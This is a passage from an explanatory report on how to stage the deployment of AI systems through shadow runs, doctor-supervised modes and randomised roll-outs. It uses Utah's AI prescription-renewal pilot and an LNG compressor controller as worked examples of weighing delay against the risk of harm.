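There is also little evidence yet of how large the benefit is. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of them were due in later phases. It had received anecdotal reports of round-the-clock access and help in several languages. Faster renewals may also have a drawback. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription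 as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems.

#### Does the cost of waiting justify skipping shadow mode?

Suppose an AI service would handle 10,000 prescription renewals in six months. Without the service, missed medicine would seriously harm one patient per 5,000 of those renewals, so a six-month wait would harm two people. If the AI had a hidden fault, it would seriously harm one patient per 2,000 renewals, or five people. With no doctor checking the AI's decisions, waiting would be better only if the chance of such a fault was above 40 per cent.

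Now suppose a doctor must approve every order and catches four out of five bad ones. Even a faulty system would then harm one person, while waiting would harm two. On these invented numbers, Doctronic was right to go straight to supervised mode. The answer would change if doctors caught fewer errors, or if most patients could have renewed their prescriptions elsewhere.

At a clinic that already renews prescriptions, by contrast, patients continue to get their medicine during a shadow run and lose only whatever improvement the AI would have brought. A service without existing patients can get most of the evidence a shadow run would provide, without the wait, by having doctors decide each case before they see the AI's answer, as suggested earlier for Doctronic.

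### Pilots that never end

Critics of staging also complain that pilots can go on indefinitely. The organisation then pays for both the AI and the people who duplicate its work, and nobody has to take responsibility for approving or cancelling the system.

Doctronic's pilot shows how this can happen for good reasons. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state originally let the whole service leave phase one after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs advances separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions of its own and the Office has approved the move. This is much safer for blood thinners, but if they make up 2 per cent of renewals, the service will have to handle 12,500 renewals before that group qualifies. This may partly explain why the pilot was still in phase one after ten months.

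A target can also be unreachable if doctors often disagree with one another. Utah requires its pilots of AI that diagnoses and treats patients to reach at least 95 per cent agreement with doctors before reviews can take place after the event instead of before it. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement with the first reviewing doctor would fall short.

A time limit helps if it forces a decision rather than triggering an automatic promotion. After six months, the signers could promote the system, cancel the project, or set one more deadline and name the evidence still missing. They should also be willing to keep a system in supervised mode permanently if the figures support it. At $10 a review, supervising 1,000 blood-thinner renewals a year costs $10,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of gathering enough evidence to end supervision.

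### Testing the system live

A randomised roll-out could replace part of the staging sequence. The organisation randomly assigns some patients or clinics to the AI, while the others continue as before, and compares outcomes between the two groups. Unlike a shadow run, this measures what doctors do with the AI's drafts and whether patients go without medicine less often.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but chance decides the order. With 12 clinics, three could switch every two months. If the team could install the system in only three clinics at a time anyway, randomising the order would not lengthen the average wait. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, such as a winter flu season, because more clinics use the AI in the later months.

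Trials like this are much better at measuring common benefits than rare harms. Suppose 10 per cent of patients normally run out of medicine and the AI lowers that to 8 per cent. A simple randomised trial with about 3,200 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the AI doubled serious harm from one patient in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. A stepped-wedge trial may need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another.

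A live trial is therefore a poor substitute for looking for dangerous faults beforehand. It would be better to run the system in shadow mode for a few weeks, then randomise its introduction in supervised mode. The trial could also measure benefits from the start, which Utah left to a later phase.

An LNG plant has too few compressors to divide into groups, but once the AI has passed its safety tests, the operator could switch it on for some days and off for others, in random order. This would separate the AI's effect from differences in weather and feed gas much better than Oman LNG's comparison of one year with the next. The operator would need to discard data from the first hours after each switch, when the previous setting would still be affecting the plant.

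### When can a stage be shorter?

A shorter stage is reasonable when people can reverse the action, the worst result is minor, errors show quickly, and something independent of the AI limits the damage. Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Worst likely result | How soon does an error show? | Independent protection | Sensible staging |
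|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a clinic for a missing document | Yes | Wasted time and a short delay | Within a day or two | Verified contact list and a cap on repeats | A few days in shadow mode, then autonomous mode with samples |
| Small compressor moves in steady running | Usually | A shutdown or a damaged machine | Seconds to minutes | Clamps and surge protection | Shadow mode until it has covered the main conditions, then a narrow closed loop |
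| Renewing a blood-pressure drug at the same dose | Until the patient takes it | Serious injury | Days to months | Fixed rules and the pharmacist | The full sequence |
| Renewing a blood thinner | Until the patient takes it | Fatal bleeding or a stroke | Hours to months | Fixed rules and the pharmacist | The full sequence, perhaps with permanent supervision |
| Controlling an LNG start-up | Only partly | Major equipment damage | Minutes, or years for hidden damage | Safety instrumented system | Simulation and advice only, for now |

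Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another. If a patient's records go to the wrong clinic, the error is found quickly if the clinic reports it, but the disclosure can't be undone. Likewise, the safety instrumented system may prevent an explosion during a bad start-up, but the heat exchanger could still need months of repairs.

An organisation can also shorten a stage by changing the action instead of accepting more risk. If the AI renews a blood-pressure drug for 30 days instead of 90, the patient returns sooner and an error has less time to do harm. If the pharmacy holds each order for four hours before dispensing it, a reviewer can still cancel a mistake. Neither change makes the AI more accurate, but both lower H, so the rest of the staging has less to achieve.

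A shorter shadow run still has to cover the conditions that matter, such as hot weather for a compressor or patients with kidney disease for a clinic. Once those cases are in the sample and experts have judged them, another three months in shadow mode may add little except delay.
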